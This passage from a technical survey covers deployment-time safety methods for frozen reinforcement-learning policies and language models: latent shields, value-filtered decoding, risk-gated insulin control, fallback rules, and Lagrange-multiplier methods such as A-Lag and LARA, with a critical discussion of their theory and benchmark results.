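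In a random environment, even a perfect critic can have a large $\Delta_t$. The correct prediction for the courier's fast route is 0.3, but an incident has a cost of 1, so $\Delta_t$ is 0.7 on a trip with an incident. An ordinary critic predicts the mean, but the theorem requires one that bounds every outcome. The errors also add up over an episode, so an error of 0.1 per step could put a 30-step episode in the grid world 3 units over budget.

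The theorem doesn't fully apply to the deployed shield. The shield's soft version can execute an action with a negative margin, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the episode stays within budget, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. The deployed threshold also multiplies the remaining budget by a factor such as 1.25. With 10 units left, an action with a predicted cost of 12.5 would then pass, even though its margin in the theorem is −2.5.

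#### Results on five benchmarks

Kwon and colleagues tested the soft shield in SafeDarkRoom, the two robot tasks with hidden obstacles, and the two speed tasks, over 100 budgets each. The table compares the results with those of SCARED alone. Its last column gives the share of executed actions that failed the shield's test.

| Environment | Change in return | Change in cost | Executed despite failing |
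|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | +54.4% | −44.1% | 1.6% |
| Point robot | +36.3% | −2.1% | 1.3% |
| Car robot | +10.1% | −1.0% | 2.0% |
| Ant speed task | +31.0% | −74.2% | 4.5% |
| HalfCheetah speed task | −39.1% | −81.3% | 25.8% |

In the grid world, the shield achieved the highest return with small budgets. With a budget near 1, its total return over fifty episodes exceeded 40, while SCARED's stayed below 10. But in the point and car tasks, it had higher costs than SCARED in the first episodes, when the history contained little information about where the obstacles were.

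Average cost stayed within budget at most levels, and the violations occurred at budgets near zero. Kwon and colleagues explain that a small critic error is enough to exceed such a budget. The soft rule probably contributes, because an action that exceeds the budget by 0.1 keeps 90% of its weight. Where obstacles are hidden, the agent may also have to hit one to find it, which no check can prevent without information about the obstacle's location. Individual episodes may have exceeded budgets that the average met.

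The hard and soft versions performed similarly in most environments, but in HalfCheetah the hard version had higher return and higher cost. Kwon and colleagues suggest that small errors there move candidates back and forth across the threshold, which changes the hard rule's decision each time.

#### Why it can't be attached to any frozen policy

The shield's parameters stay fixed at deployment, but Kwon and colleagues train its encoder and critics together with the policy, which shares the encoder. In the grid world, the shield also selects actions during training. An operator with someone else's frozen policy can copy the shield's decision rule but would have to train a new critic on whatever inputs are available.

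An ablation in the grid world shows how much this matters:

| Version | Return per episode | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | 0.625 | 1.660 |
| Predictive training without the shield | 0.808 | 2.002 |
| Shield without predictive training | 0.770 | 1.747 |
| Both | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Much of the gain in return comes from a better base policy, since two-thirds of it appears without the shield. Neither the shield nor predictive training alone reduced cost below SCARED's. The version without predictive training still trained its critic together with the policy, so even its result may overstate how well a critic added later would work.

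When the policy and the check share an encoder, one fault can also disable both. The robot policies were trained on histories of about 20 episodes. When Kwon and colleagues ran them for 100, the point robot's cost rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100, and its return roughly halved. They kept the input window at its training length, so the cause was not simply an overlong input. A critic that takes observations directly as input might not fail at the same time.

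### Value-filtered decoding for language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a response may become harmful only after many of them. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, filter each token by the chance that the finished response will be safe. If $x$ is the prompt and text so far, $V(x)$ is the probability of a safe response when the base model writes the rest. With a cost of 1 for an unsafe response, this is one minus the expected cost, so requiring $V \ge c$ is the same as limiting expected cost to $1-c$. The filtered policy is

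$$\pi_c(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[V(x,y) \ge c]}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[V(x,y') \ge c]}.$$

This is the latent shield's hard rule with a fixed threshold instead of the remaining budget. Among all policies that never choose a token with a value below $c$, it is the closest to the base model in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

#### The safety floor

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, for every prompt, the filtered policy is at least as likely as the base model to produce a safe response. They also prove that this probability never falls below $c$ after any token the filter accepts. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. At each step, removing tokens with values below $c$ can only raise the average value, and filtering later tokens can only raise it further.

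The floor holds under the assumptions that the filter uses the exact value function and that some token always passes. Given exact values, the second assumption is needed only for the first token. The value of a text is the average value of its possible continuations, so if the text has a value of at least $c$, at least one continuation does too.

Under these assumptions, the filter would do better than the floor. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so an exact filter with any positive $c$ would block every token that completed an unsafe response, and all its responses would be safe. Real systems fall short of this because they estimate the values and examine only a sample of the tokens.

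#### When the value is learned

Einbinder and colleagues estimate the value from the language model's hidden states with a small network. To train it, they sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts and used a language model to label the responses. The base model stays frozen, so unlike the latent shield, this method can be added to an existing model if its hidden states are accessible. On average, the estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the part of the response, so a threshold of 0.9 on such estimates doesn't mean a 90% chance of safety.

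Estimates can also make the filter block a good token or accept a bad one, so filtering no longer guarantees the floor or an improvement over the base model. On one question about petrol bombs, the judge rated the base model's response safe and the filtered response unsafe.

Conformal calibration restores a different guarantee, which limits unnecessary interventions even if the estimates are poor. Einbinder and colleagues record the lowest estimated value in each held-out response that was safe without filtering, then set $c$ so that only a chosen share $\alpha$ of new safe responses should fall below it at any point. This doesn't limit harm, because a filter with a useless estimator can meet the guarantee without intervening on most unsafe responses.

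The table gives their results on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations for testing helpfulness and harmlessness, with 40 candidate tokens per step. Without the filter, 84% of responses were harmless.

| Permitted share of safe responses changed ($\alpha$) | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 1.5% |
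| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 68.0% |

In the first row, the filter changed about 17% of responses. Most of these were probably unsafe, because the filter is allowed to change only 5% of safe ones. Yet the share of harmless responses didn't rise. At a low threshold, the filter may detect a bad response and replace a token without changing the direction of the text. Moving from 65% to 85% brought no further gain, while the fallback rate rose sevenfold. The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret, since the judge counted a correct answer to a harmful request as helpful.

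The same language model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the filter may have learned the model's errors and the evaluation may have missed them. Einbinder and colleagues checked 280 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with 256.

#### Hard or soft

Kwon and colleagues prefer soft reweighting because a small error in an estimate can't flip a decision, but Einbinder and colleagues prefer a hard filter because errors in estimates far from the threshold don't affect it. They compare the filter with a rule that multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where any error in the estimate $V$ changes the weights. If no estimate is wrong by more than $\eta$, errors can shift up to $\tanh(\lambda\eta/2)$ of the probability from some tokens to others, or 46% for $\lambda = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

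For the hard filter, the shift depends on how much probability lies within $\eta$ of the threshold. Suppose 90% of the probability passes with exact values. If 2% lies just above the threshold and 2% just below it, errors can shift at most 2.2%. But if half the probability passes and 40% lies just on each side, they can shift 80%. So a hard filter is more robust when few candidates are borderline. The latent shield's soft rule falls between blocking and reweighting, because it leaves the weights alone below the threshold and lowers them gradually above it.

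Einbinder and colleagues also tested robustness by adding noise to the value estimates, and the hard filter produced more harmless responses than the exponential rule in 14 of 15 settings. However, they set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which increases the safest token's weight by at most 22% relative to the least safe. The exponential rule was barely steering the model, so we can learn little from this comparison about how a stronger version would perform under noise.

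### When no candidate passes

The choice of fallback matters because the fallback applies in the situations the critic rates as most dangerous. Most of the methods above choose the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, and value-filtered decoding does the same by taking the token with the highest value. This always produces an action and needs no extra training, but the action has already failed the check. If 1 unit of budget remains and the candidates have predicted costs of 4, 5 and 6, the system executes the first and probably exceeds the budget by 3. The lowest prediction is also the most likely to be an underestimate.

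Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, use a lowest-risk fallback in a controller that chooses insulin doses every three minutes. From recent glucose readings and doses, a network predicts how likely each possible dose is to cause a safety violation soon. The controller drops every dose above a fixed risk threshold. From the rest it picks the highest value under

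$$Q^{\text{gate}}(a) = (1-\hat\rho(a))\,\max_m Q_m(a) + \hat\rho(a)\,\min_m Q_m(a),$$

where $\hat\rho(a)$ is the predicted risk and the $Q_m$ are several reward critics. A low-risk dose therefore gets an optimistic estimate of its value, and a high-risk one gets a pessimistic estimate. If every dose exceeds the threshold, the controller gives the one with the lowest predicted risk.

In a simulator with virtual patients, risk gating kept glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time for adults and 71.6% for adolescents, the highest of the methods compared. Some of the other methods caused less low blood sugar in adults but more high blood sugar. These results don't isolate the effect of the fallback. The reward critics also learn together with the risk predictor, so only the predictor, the threshold and the fallback would carry over to a frozen policy.

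A short horizon makes the predictor easier to train, but the fallback then depends only on near-term risk. If a predictor covered only low blood sugar in the next hour, the action with the lowest predicted risk would usually be to give no insulin, and repeating that action could cause dangerously high blood sugar. A fixed risk threshold also does not account for the remaining budget. A hundred actions that each have an independent 1% risk of a violation have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

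When SaFormer rejects all the candidates, it samples again, with no limit on the number of attempts. This works if the base policy proposes safe actions reasonably often. Suppose instead that only 1% of its proposals are safe, and that the critic passes all of these and 5% of the unsafe ones. Then only $0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05) = 17\%$ of the actions that pass are safe, so repeated sampling ends in an unsafe action 83% of the time. If the system switches to a fixed safe action after ten rejections, the share of unsafe actions falls to 38%.

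Sampling more candidates from a frozen policy may not help. In the HalfCheetah task, no candidate passed in about a fifth of decisions, even though some of the budget remained, and raising the number of samples from 1 to 16 barely changed this fraction.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest predicted cost | Only the critic and the existing candidates | Executes an action that failed the check, often one with an underestimated cost |
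| Resampling | A base policy that sometimes proposes safe actions | Keeps trying until the critic makes a mistake, unless there is a limit |
| Recovery policy | Training data from situations close to failure | Meets situations that its training didn't cover |
| Fixed action, such as stopping or refusing | An action that is safe wherever the check might use it | Stopping may itself be dangerous, for example on a motorway |
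| Soft reweighting without a fallback | Some candidates with clearly lower predicted costs than others | Returns to the base policy when all candidates are about equally bad |

For most systems, a reasonable order is to resample a few times and then use a fixed action or a recovery policy. If neither exists, the last resort is the action with the lowest predicted cost. The operator should log every use of the fallback. When the fallback supplies a fifth of all actions, as it would under a hard check in HalfCheetah, it is a substantial part of the deployed policy, and the operator should measure its reward and cost separately.

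## Adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during deployment

Soft reweighting meets a budget on average only if its strength suits how the base policy tends to act. Constrained training finds this strength automatically by updating the Lagrange multiplier. An operator can run the same update alongside a frozen policy, but then something other than training has to make the actions change with the multiplier.

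### What the multiplier does in training

PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes actions with positive advantages more likely and limits how far one update can move the policy. Ray, Achiam and Amodei used adaptive penalties of this kind as baselines in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that nobody can work out the right fixed penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

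With a single cost, the advantage that drives each update has the form that *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives:

$$\hat A = \hat A_r - \lambda \hat A_c.$$

Here $\hat A_r$ and $\hat A_c$ are the reward and cost advantages. For a courier who drives fast on 60% of trips, the fast route has a reward advantage of 1.6 and a cost advantage of 0.12. At $\lambda = 10$, the combined advantage $\hat A_r - \lambda \hat A_c$ is +0.4, so the next update makes fast trips more likely. At $\lambda = 15$, it is −0.2, so the update makes them less likely. The algorithm then measures the mean cost again and adjusts $\lambda$.

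The multiplier affects the courier's behaviour only through these changes to the weights, so it had no effect on the frozen imitator. Ji and colleagues built InferenceGuard around a budget tracker for a related reason. They wanted to leave the language model unchanged, and Lagrangian methods generally need gradients in the model itself.

PPO-Lagrangian already lacks a strong guarantee, so adjusting its multiplier during deployment does not sacrifice one. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) calls it an open question whether the algorithm satisfies any worst-case limit on cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier is still adapting.

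### Reweighting the action probabilities

If a frozen policy outputs action probabilities, the program around it can change them before sampling. Let $\pi_0(a)$ be the base policy's probability of action $a$ in the current situation and $\hat c(a)$ the action's predicted cost. The program samples from

$$\pi_\lambda(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \sum_{a'} \pi_0(a')\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a')}.$$

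At $\lambda = 0$ the reweighted policy is the same as the base policy, and a larger $\lambda$ moves probability towards actions with low predicted cost. An operator who can't read the probabilities can draw many candidates from the base policy and choose among them with weights $e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}$. Reweighting has no effect if the base policy always returns the same action.

This rule is the best compromise between staying close to the base policy and lowering predicted cost. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the two distributions. For any distribution $\pi$ over actions,

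$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat c] = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\, e^{-\lambda \hat c(a)}} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) - \log Z_\lambda.$$

The term $\log Z_\lambda$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence from $\pi_\lambda$ is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$. So $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique minimizer, and no distribution with the same or a lower predicted cost is closer to the base policy.

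Expected predicted cost also never rises with the multiplier. Differentiating the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ gives $\frac{d}{d\lambda}\pi_\lambda(a) = \pi_\lambda(a)\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c] - \hat c(a)\big)$, so actions that cost more than the current average lose probability. Multiplying by $\hat c(a)$ and summing over actions gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c] = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c]\big)^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat c^2] = -\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat c) \le 0.$$

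The variance of the predicted cost also determines how much the multiplier can change the policy's behavior. If every likely action has the same predicted cost, the variance is zero and no multiplier changes anything. The multiplier also has little effect if the policy almost always chooses nearly the same action. Suppose a driving policy chooses a speed from a normal distribution with mean 20 and variance 4, and predicted cost rises by 0.5 for each unit of speed. Reweighting with $\lambda = 2$ lowers the mean speed by $2 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 4$, to 16. If the speed's variance were 0.04, the same multiplier would lower the mean by only 0.04.

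### Why the courier needs 3.7 instead of 13.3

The imitator's odds of driving fast are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. With a predicted cost of 0.3 for the fast route and 0 for the slow one, reweighting multiplies these odds by $e^{-0.3\lambda}$. The constrained optimum drives fast on a third of trips, which means odds of 0.5, so the multiplier has to cut the odds to a third of their original value:

$$e^{-0.3\lambda} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 3}{0.3} \approx 3.7.$$

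The multiplier of 13.3 from the original constrained problem trades off cost against reward, but the reweighting formula contains no reward. The formula trades off cost against departure from the imitator, so the right multiplier depends on how the imitator behaves and would be the same if fast trips earned a reward of 100. For an imitator that drives fast on 90% of trips, the right multiplier is 9.6.

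A multiplier saved from training is therefore the wrong setting for a reweighted policy. With a multiplier of 13.3, the imitator would drive fast on under 3% of trips and earn 6.1 per trip, which gives up nearly all the reward that the budget allows.

The original loop couldn't settle on a mixture of routes because all mixtures scored the same when the multiplier was 13.3. In the reweighted policy, the KL term breaks this tie by penalising large departures more than proportionally, so each multiplier has exactly one best mixture. If the operator finds the value 3.7, the multiplier can stay there.

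The operator can find the multiplier by applying the usual update to observed costs. Suppose the operator measures the mean cost over each batch of 100 trips and uses a step size of 10. Ignoring sampling noise, the multiplier rises to 0.8 after the first batch and 1.4 after the second. After ten batches it is 3.3, and the courier drives fast on 36% of trips.

### A-Lag

In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) built this scheme for an in-context learner. Their method, A-Lag (action-level Lagrangian), starts from Safe AD, the algorithm-distillation baseline from the SCARED experiments. A-Lag adds a cost head and a multiplier that changes between episodes.

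The cost head is a single linear layer that takes the network's last hidden layer as input and predicts each action's immediate cost. Its training target is the observed cost divided by the standard deviation of cost in the training data. For continuous actions, the prediction is a quadratic function of the action, which keeps the reweighted distribution Gaussian and easy to sample from.

Kwon and colleagues train the head alongside the policy but stop its error from changing the rest of the network. The head therefore uses features that the network learned for predicting actions. In principle, someone with access to hidden states and a log of costs could fit the same head to a finished policy.

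During deployment the weights stay fixed. The multiplier starts at 0, applies to every action in an episode, and changes only when the episode ends:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \Pi_{[0,\lambda_{\max}]}\left(\lambda_k + \eta\, \frac{G_c(\tau_k) - B_0}{B_{\max}}\right).$$

Here $G_c(\tau_k)$ is the cost of episode $k$, $B_0$ is the budget, and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the environment's range, which serves as a fixed scale. $\Pi$ keeps the result between 0 and the cap $\lambda_{\max}$.

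In the grid world, the scale is 15, and the step size and the cap are both 1. Suppose the budget is 5 and the first three episodes cost 11, 8 and 3:

| Episode | Multiplier during the episode | Weight kept by an action one standard deviation costlier | Episode cost | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 11 | $0 + 6/15 = 0.40$ |
| 2 | 0.40 | 67% | 8 | $0.40 + 3/15 = 0.60$ |
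| 3 | 0.60 | 55% | 3 | $0.60 - 2/15 = 0.47$ |

Kwon and colleagues tune only the cap for each environment. They try fixed multipliers on training tasks and set the cap to the largest tested value up to which return stays above 75% of its unpenalised level. The resulting caps range from 1 to 30. The step size always equals the cap, so in an environment with a cap of 30, the same costs and scale would give multipliers of 12, 18 and 14.

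#### Dynamic budgets in the training data

Kwon and colleagues also replaced Safe AD's PPO-Lagrangian histories, which covered few budgets, with histories from a scripted teacher that sees only what the student will see. The teacher first searches for the hidden goal or speed limit, exploring more when more budget remains, then switches to an expert policy that uses the result. Each history's budget is drawn at random from the whole range in the dynamic-budget version and set to the maximum in the fixed-budget version.

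The cost label at each step is the remaining budget, whereas the Constrained Decision Transformer's label is the cost incurred from that step on. Since the teacher often incurs less cost than the budget allows, using the budget as the label should help the student treat it as a limit rather than a total to match.

Kwon and colleagues measured the variety of the training histories by dividing the possible pairs of reward and cost targets into 400 cells. In the grid world, the dynamic-budget histories reached all 400 cells, while the fixed-budget histories reached 179. Training on the fixed-budget histories lowered Safe AD's return there by 0.167 and raised its mean cost by about 0.8 and its violation rate by 8.5 percentage points. With dynamic budgets, return nearly doubled in the two robot navigation tasks, but cost fell for both Safe AD and A-Lag only in the grid world and HalfCheetah. Some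 of the gain may come from matching the test conditions, where budgets also varied.

The teacher itself exceeded its budget in 5% of grid-world episodes and in up to a third of car-robot episodes, depending on the quality of the expert. It also needs a hand-written search procedure for each environment. An operator who receives a frozen policy can't change the data it learned from, and so can add only the cost head and the multiplier.

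#### Results in five environments

The tests used unseen tasks of the same five kinds as the latent shield's tests. Each deployment had its own budget, and both methods trained on the dynamic-budget histories. Return is averaged over the last three episodes and cost over all episodes. For the point and car robots, return is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

| Environment | Return: Safe AD | Return: A-Lag | Mean cost: Safe AD | Mean cost: A-Lag |
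|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.894 | 0.832 | 3.85 | 3.45 |
| Point robot | 0.173 | 0.164 | 10.04 | 9.69 |
| Car robot | 0.489 | 0.461 | 14.77 | 11.80 |
| HalfCheetah speed task | 206.7 | 218.5 | 3.70 | 3.59 |
| Ant speed task | 350.9 | 286.4 | 5.55 | 4.08 |

A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in all five environments and a lower return in four. But these are separately trained networks, and part of the difference comes from variation between training runs. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran the A-Lag networks again with the multiplier held at 0, which isolates its effect:

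| Environment | Return | Mean cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.877 → 0.832 | 3.64 → 3.45 | 0.209 → 0.180 | 0.54 → 0.39 |
| Point robot | 0.156 → 0.164 | 10.20 → 9.69 | 0.139 → 0.137 | 4.24 → 3.88 |
| Car robot | 0.506 → 0.461 | 14.28 → 11.80 | 0.201 → 0.164 | 5.72 → 3.99 |
| HalfCheetah speed task | 220.9 → 218.5 | 3.89 → 3.59 | 0.182 → 0.158 | 2.20 → 1.99 |
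| Ant speed task | 289.0 → 286.4 | 3.54 → 4.08 | 0.210 → 0.184 | 1.56 → 2.23 |

The multiplier clearly helped in the car task, where it lowered mean cost by 17% but also lowered return by 9%. The cost reductions were smaller in the grid world and HalfCheetah, and for the point robot the change in violations was too small to distinguish from chance.

In Ant, the multiplier cut the violation rate from 0.210 to 0.184 but raised excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. Excess cost is the violation rate times the average overshoot of a violating episode, so the average overshoot rose from about 7 units to about 12. A-Lag already had a lower cost than Safe AD in this environment at $\lambda = 0$, so the multiplier doesn't explain that advantage.

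The result also varies greatly between training runs. Across the three Ant networks, the multiplier changed mean cost by −0.06, +0.22 and +1.45, so nearly all the increase comes from one network. An operator would normally have only one frozen network and couldn't tell in advance how the multiplier would affect it. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) targets large overshoots by adjusting the multiplier during training according to the average of the worst recent episodes. This requires a window of episodes, and an Ant deployment lasts only ten.

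#### Where the monotone result stops applying

For a single step with the history fixed, raising the multiplier never raises the predicted cost. Over a whole episode, cost can rise with the multiplier because a changed action leads to a different state. Kwon and colleagues tried a range of fixed multipliers on the training tasks. As the multiplier increased, the violation rate fell fairly steadily in the grid world and the speed tasks, but it sometimes rose in the navigation tasks.

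One likely reason is that the cost head predicts only immediate cost. If the courier's danger lies in the tunnel, even a very high multiplier won't change what the courier does at the depot, and by the time it reaches the tunnel entrance, it may be too late to turn away. Replacing the head with a cost critic would help, but the critic's predictions depend on later actions, which the multiplier keeps changing.

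The benefit of adapting the multiplier is also uncertain. In four environments, the adaptive multiplier led to a lower mean cost than a fixed one chosen on training tasks, but in Ant it led to a higher mean cost. The difference in the grid world was tiny (3.45 against 3.47). Where the difference was larger, as in the car task, the adaptive multiplier was usually higher than the fixed one, so a higher fixed value might have done as well.

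A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD also depends on the training data. When Kwon and colleagues retrained both with half as many histories and five different mixtures of strong and weak experts, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 cases. In Ant with only weak experts, A-Lag's cost was 18.95, compared with 6.15 for Safe AD. They also trained a Constrained Decision Transformer on the main data. Its mean cost in Ant was 43.2, but their version received its two targets once per context instead of at every step, so this result is weak evidence about the original design.

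### LARA

A language-model operator often can't wait for harmful responses before raising the price of harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compute the multiplier before deployment from sampled responses. Like InferenceGuard, their method, LARA, scores each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a reward model $r(x,y)$ and a cost model $c(x,y)$. The problem is

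$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le b,$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly the solution stays near the base model $\pi_0$. For a fixed multiplier, the derivation above applies with $(\lambda c - r)/\beta$ in place of $\lambda \hat c$, and the best policy gives each response the weight

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

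Both of the courier's multipliers appear in this formula. The odds of the fast route become $1.5\, e^{(4 - 0.3\lambda)/\beta}$, and setting these odds to 0.5 gives $\lambda = 13.3 + 3.7\beta$. The first term offsets the fast route's extra reward, and the second lowers the odds from the imitator's 1.5 to 0.5.

#### Reducing the problem to one number

Substituting the best policy back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, the dual:

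$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right] + \lambda b.$$

The slope of $g$ is $g'(\lambda) = b - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$, the budget minus the expected cost at that multiplier. Its second derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by $\beta$, which is never negative, so $g$ is convex. If some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget, the lowest value of $g$ equals the best value of the constrained problem. The search over all possible policies then reduces to finding the $\lambda$ at which the slope is zero.

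The calibration has four steps:

1. Sample several responses from the base model for each of a set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each.
2. Score every response once with the reward and cost models.
3. For a trial value of $\lambda$, reweight the sampled responses and compute their expected cost. If it is over budget, try a higher $\lambda$, and otherwise a lower one.
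4. Halve the search interval each time until $\lambda$ is precise enough, then use $r - \lambda c$ as the score when choosing responses.

Step 3 reuses the same samples, so it needs no new text. Chittepu and colleagues repeated the whole search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set in about two minutes, and deployed the 97.5th percentile of the results as a cautious choice. By contrast, *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which also uses a dual for frozen language models, describes an iterative search for the multiplier as requiring too much computation during inference.

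They also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the true one as the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt grow, but their error bound is far too loose to justify using 20 responses. If the reward and cost scores lie between −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$, and the search covers multipliers up to 1, the theorem allows using 20 responses per prompt to cause an error of about 345 in the slope, which can't itself exceed 2. Getting that bound below 1 would take about 2.4 million responses per prompt, so the evidence that 20 are enough comes from experiments.

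#### Whole responses and single tokens

LARA's multiplier has its exact meaning when the program samples whole responses and chooses among them. The experiments used best-of-20, which samples 20 responses and keeps the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. This differs slightly from the theory, which describes drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight. Chittepu and colleagues advise sampling at least as many responses at deployment as in calibration, because with fewer samples the chosen responses stay closer to the base model than the calibration assumed.

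For methods that choose one token at a time, the multiplier is a heuristic. The correct probability for the next token depends on the weights of all the responses that could follow it, and there are too many to sum over. Token-level methods approximate that sum with a score for the unfinished text, and the quality of the score varies by method. ARGS uses a reward model trained on finished responses. CD-Q trains a network to predict the finished response's score, much like a cost critic, and it did best of the three token-level methods tested.

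#### Budgets and results

Chittepu and colleagues calibrated a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model at several budgets, then measured its mean cost score under best-of-20 sampling. Scores can be negative, and lower scores are safer.

| Budget | Multiplier | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
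| −5.00 | None | Infeasible |

The mean cost stayed within every feasible budget and followed it closely. The multiplier rises quickly near the limit of what the base model can produce, from 1.66 to 17.37. At a budget of −5, no multiplier works, because reweighting can only choose among responses the base model already generates. The same calibration also met the budget for a Qwen model and a larger Llama model.

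Chittepu and colleagues based the budgets on the models' own scores, not on an outside standard of harm. They chose −4 for Llama because its mean cost was already low, and 0.8 for Qwen because its mean cost was higher. Meeting these budgets therefore doesn't make the two models equally safe.

Researchers compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 test prompts, using a separate pair of reward and cost models to score the responses. Best-of-20 with the calibrated multiplier had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which fine-tunes the model on preference data, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the model with a multiplier, had the best balance overall. All the token-level methods were less helpful than the unmodified base model.

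The result was less favourable when a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the same responses. Best-of-20 scored about the same with no multiplier, the calibrated multiplier or a larger one. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges, and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it merges the two qualities. That is plausible, but the cost model may instead measure something that other judges' ratings barely reflect, and human ratings would be needed to decide.

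### Overspending before the correction

A multiplier that rises in response to cost can only reach its working value after the policy has overspent. Adding up A-Lag's updates shows by how much. As long as the multiplier never hits its cap, $K$ episodes satisfy

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_c(\tau_k) - B_0 \ \le\ \frac{B_{\max}}{K} \cdot \frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\eta}.$$

In the worked sequence, the three episodes have a total cost of 22 against a combined budget of 15. The average excess of 2.33 per episode equals $15 \times 0.467 / 3$, so the multiplier is the accumulated excess divided by 15. Because A-Lag's step size equals its cap, the right-hand side is at most $B_{\max}/K$, which is 0.3 per episode in the grid world but 2.5 in the robot navigation tasks, where deployments are shorter. The bound requires no assumption about the cost head, but it stops applying once the multiplier reaches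 its cap, which happens soon if the head is useless.

With a step size of 10 and batches of 100 trips, the multiplier reaches 3.7 only after the courier has had 37 more incidents than the budget allowed. After that, it holds the average at the budget but never makes up for those 37. A step size of 50 would reduce the excess to about 7, but random variation in a batch would then typically move the multiplier by 1.5 and the share of fast trips by about ten percentage points. A-Lag also resets the multiplier to zero at the start of each deployment, so the multiplier gives no protection in the first episode on every new task.

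LARA avoids this initial excess cost by calibrating the multiplier in advance, but a fixed multiplier is right only for the kinds of prompts in the calibration set. Suppose an operator sets the courier's multiplier to 3.7 using city trips, then sends the van on rural trips, where the imitator would drive fast 90% of the time. Reweighting lowers the odds of driving fast from 9 to 3, so the van still drives fast on 75% of trips, at a mean cost of 0.225. Taking the 97.5th percentile of resampled multipliers helps little, because every resample contains only city trips. Chittepu and colleagues offer that step as a heuristic without a guarantee.

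Calibrating on both kinds of trip brings the average cost to the limit but leaves rural trips above it. With equal numbers of each, a multiplier of 7.1 gives a mean cost of exactly 0.1, averaged from 0.045 in the city and 0.155 in the countryside. In a language model, a harmless majority of prompts could offset a harmful minority in the same way. The operator could calibrate a separate multiplier for each group that matters, if the program can recognise the groups. Learning a multiplier for every state is difficult even in training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the standard update makes such multipliers oscillate, because an overshoot in one state spreads to neighbouring states.

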